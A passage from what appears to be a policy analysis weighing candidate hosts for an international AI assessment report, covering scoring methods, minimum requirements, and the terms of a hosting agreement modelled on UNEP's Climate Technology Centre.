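The table also gives both uncertain candidates the same *u*, but their values could differ. If the network turned out to be strong and the Council weak, all three candidates would score 9 with equal weights.

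The number of points for each rating is also a choice, because the word "strong" does not imply three points rather than four. If Strong counted as 4 instead of 3, the OECD would get 10 and the Council 10 + *u*, so the Council would lead even with weak competence.

Newer ratings don't help much. On the same scale, the UN's record by late 2026 gets one Strong, for inclusiveness, and three Mixed. The UK institute also gets one Strong, for competence, and three Mixed. Both therefore score 9 when the ratings are added and 24 when they are multiplied, the same as the OECD. The totals don't show that these three organisations have very different problems.

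### Why some weaknesses need a minimum

Adding up the scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on any other. Suppose a candidate scored 3 each on independence, robustness and inclusiveness, but 1 on competence, too weak to finish a report. Its total of 10 would beat the OECD's 9.

Multiplying the ratings, as people sometimes suggest, doesn't reliably prevent this. A low rating reduces the whole result, but the imaginary candidate would still beat the OECD, with 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 against 24. Multiplying excludes a hopeless candidate only if the lowest rating counts as zero, which amounts to a minimum requirement and is clearer if stated openly as one.

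Two minimum requirements seem necessary for the AI report's host. The first is proven competence, because a host that can't publish on time fails whatever its other merits. The second is Chinese participation on equal terms, because an assessment without it would leave out one of the two leading AI countries. Equal terms should mean that Chinese experts can become writers and reviewers by the same procedure as everyone else, see drafts at the same time, and have the same right to record a disagreement. Americans should have the same terms, but none of the candidates would have much difficulty finding American experts.

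In the 2024 ratings, no candidate clearly met the requirements for both competence and equal Chinese participation. The OECD met the competence requirement, but it was doubtful whether China could take part as an equal. The Council has a Chinese member organisation on the same footing as the others, but the Council's competence was uncertain. The network's competence was also uncertain, and it wasn't known whether its members would admit a Chinese institute.

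The options are a little better in late 2026. The UK institute passes the first test because it has proved that it can run the report. It passes the second narrowly: China's government nominates an adviser under the same rules as 28 others, but only one writer is at a Chinese organisation. The UN clearly passes the second test but still lacks the technical staff to pass the first. Passing both tests only makes the UK institute eligible. It is still rated Mixed on independence and robustness, so passing is not enough reason to leave the report in London.

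Minimum scores also have drawbacks. They exclude a candidate that falls just short, even if the gap is smaller than the judges' margin of error. They can also reward good paperwork, as in 2012, when many losing bids for the Climate Technology Centre failed partly because they didn't give enough detail. Judges for the AI report should be able to interview candidates, check references and ask for missing documents.

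If too few candidates pass, governments can make a conditional appointment. They might choose the Council, for instance, provided that it hires four people with experience of testing AI models and secures funding for two editions by an agreed date. The UK would keep the secretariat until then, and a second candidate would stay in reserve.

Minimum scores work best for weaknesses that nobody can fix after the host is appointed. A hosting agreement can deal with many of the others.

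### What a hosting agreement can repair

A hosting agreement needs a signatory on each side. UNEP's counterpart is the conference of governments that created the Climate Technology Centre. The AI report has no such body and no legal existence, so the governments that support it would have to sign, or set up an association to do so. Otherwise, the host would be making promises without a counterpart, as Britain did in January 2025.

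In June 2026 governments listed what UNEP's new agreement to host the Climate Technology Centre should contain. The list, in UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), includes the appointment of a director and core staff, the budget, the host's own contributions, disputes, renewal and termination. It is a useful starting point, but it doesn't cover who controls a report's text, because the centre doesn't publish scientific assessments.

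Money for the AI report should go into a separate fund reserved for the report, so that a host in financial trouble can't spend it elsewhere and outsiders can calculate how far the report depends on each donor. The agreement should also cap what the host charges for administration. In 2012 UNEP's group expected administration to take 16% of a $10 million budget but 10% of a $30 million one, so a small programme may pay proportionally more. At 16%, an AI report with a hypothetical budget of 2 million would pay 320,000, enough for about three staff at 100,000 each.

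The hosting agreement should set out specific terms that protect editorial autonomy, because a promise of autonomy is not enough. It should give the chair the final say over the text, let the host comment only as one reviewer among many, and allow the secretariat to publish on the agreed date without anyone's clearance. A host that disagreed with a finding could say so in public but couldn't delay the report.

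Staff appointments are easy to overlook. UNEP appoints the centre's director, who prepares the budget and manages the money. If the AI report's host likewise appointed the head of the secretariat, it could influence the work through that person. The chair and a few outside scientists could draw up a shortlist from which the host must choose. The host should also need their consent to move the head of the secretariat to another job in the middle of an edition.

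A review date would give governments a regular chance to change hosts without accusing anyone of failure. The Climate Technology Centre now runs until the end of 2041, in three periods of five years, and UNEP must pass an independent review before each renewal. Five years seems long for a field that changes as fast as AI, and three might be better. The review should start at least eighteen months before the term ends, because choosing a host took about a year in both climate cases and a new host needs time to hire staff.

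Exit terms matter most if the relationship breaks down. UNEP's list has a heading for termination but none for handing the work over to a successor. For the AI report, the agreement should require a full edition's notice and pass any money left in the fund to the next host. It should also cover the drafts, the review comments, the web address and the right to use the report's name. Contracts with companies that share confidential data need a clause allowing a transfer, or the new host will have to renegotiate each one. Secretariats can survive such moves. The Stop TB Partnership, which coordinates work on tuberculosis, continued after moving from the World Health Organization to UNOPS in 2015.

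### What it cannot repair

Some of these terms would be hard to enforce. UN bodies and many other international organisations are immune from lawsuits, and a government can change its policy regardless of what an earlier minister signed. In practice, the main penalty for a host that breaks its promises is losing the report. That threat is credible only if the exit terms work and another organisation is willing to take over.

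Even if an agreement fully protects staff on paper, those who want a permanent job with the host may avoid annoying it. An agreement also can't stop a donor from leaving once its pledge runs out, or exempt a host from sanctions and export controls.

How much a hosting agreement can help depends on the candidate. An agreement with the OECD could deny its 38 member governments any say over the text, but it couldn't make China a member or remove the suspicion that the organisation belongs to rich countries. The UK could accept a firm end date and outside control over senior appointments, but it would still rely on American goodwill for access to new models. The Council mainly lacks money and technical staff, which other organisations can supply under contract. But those organisations can recall staff they have lent, so the Council would need to employ at least a few of its own.
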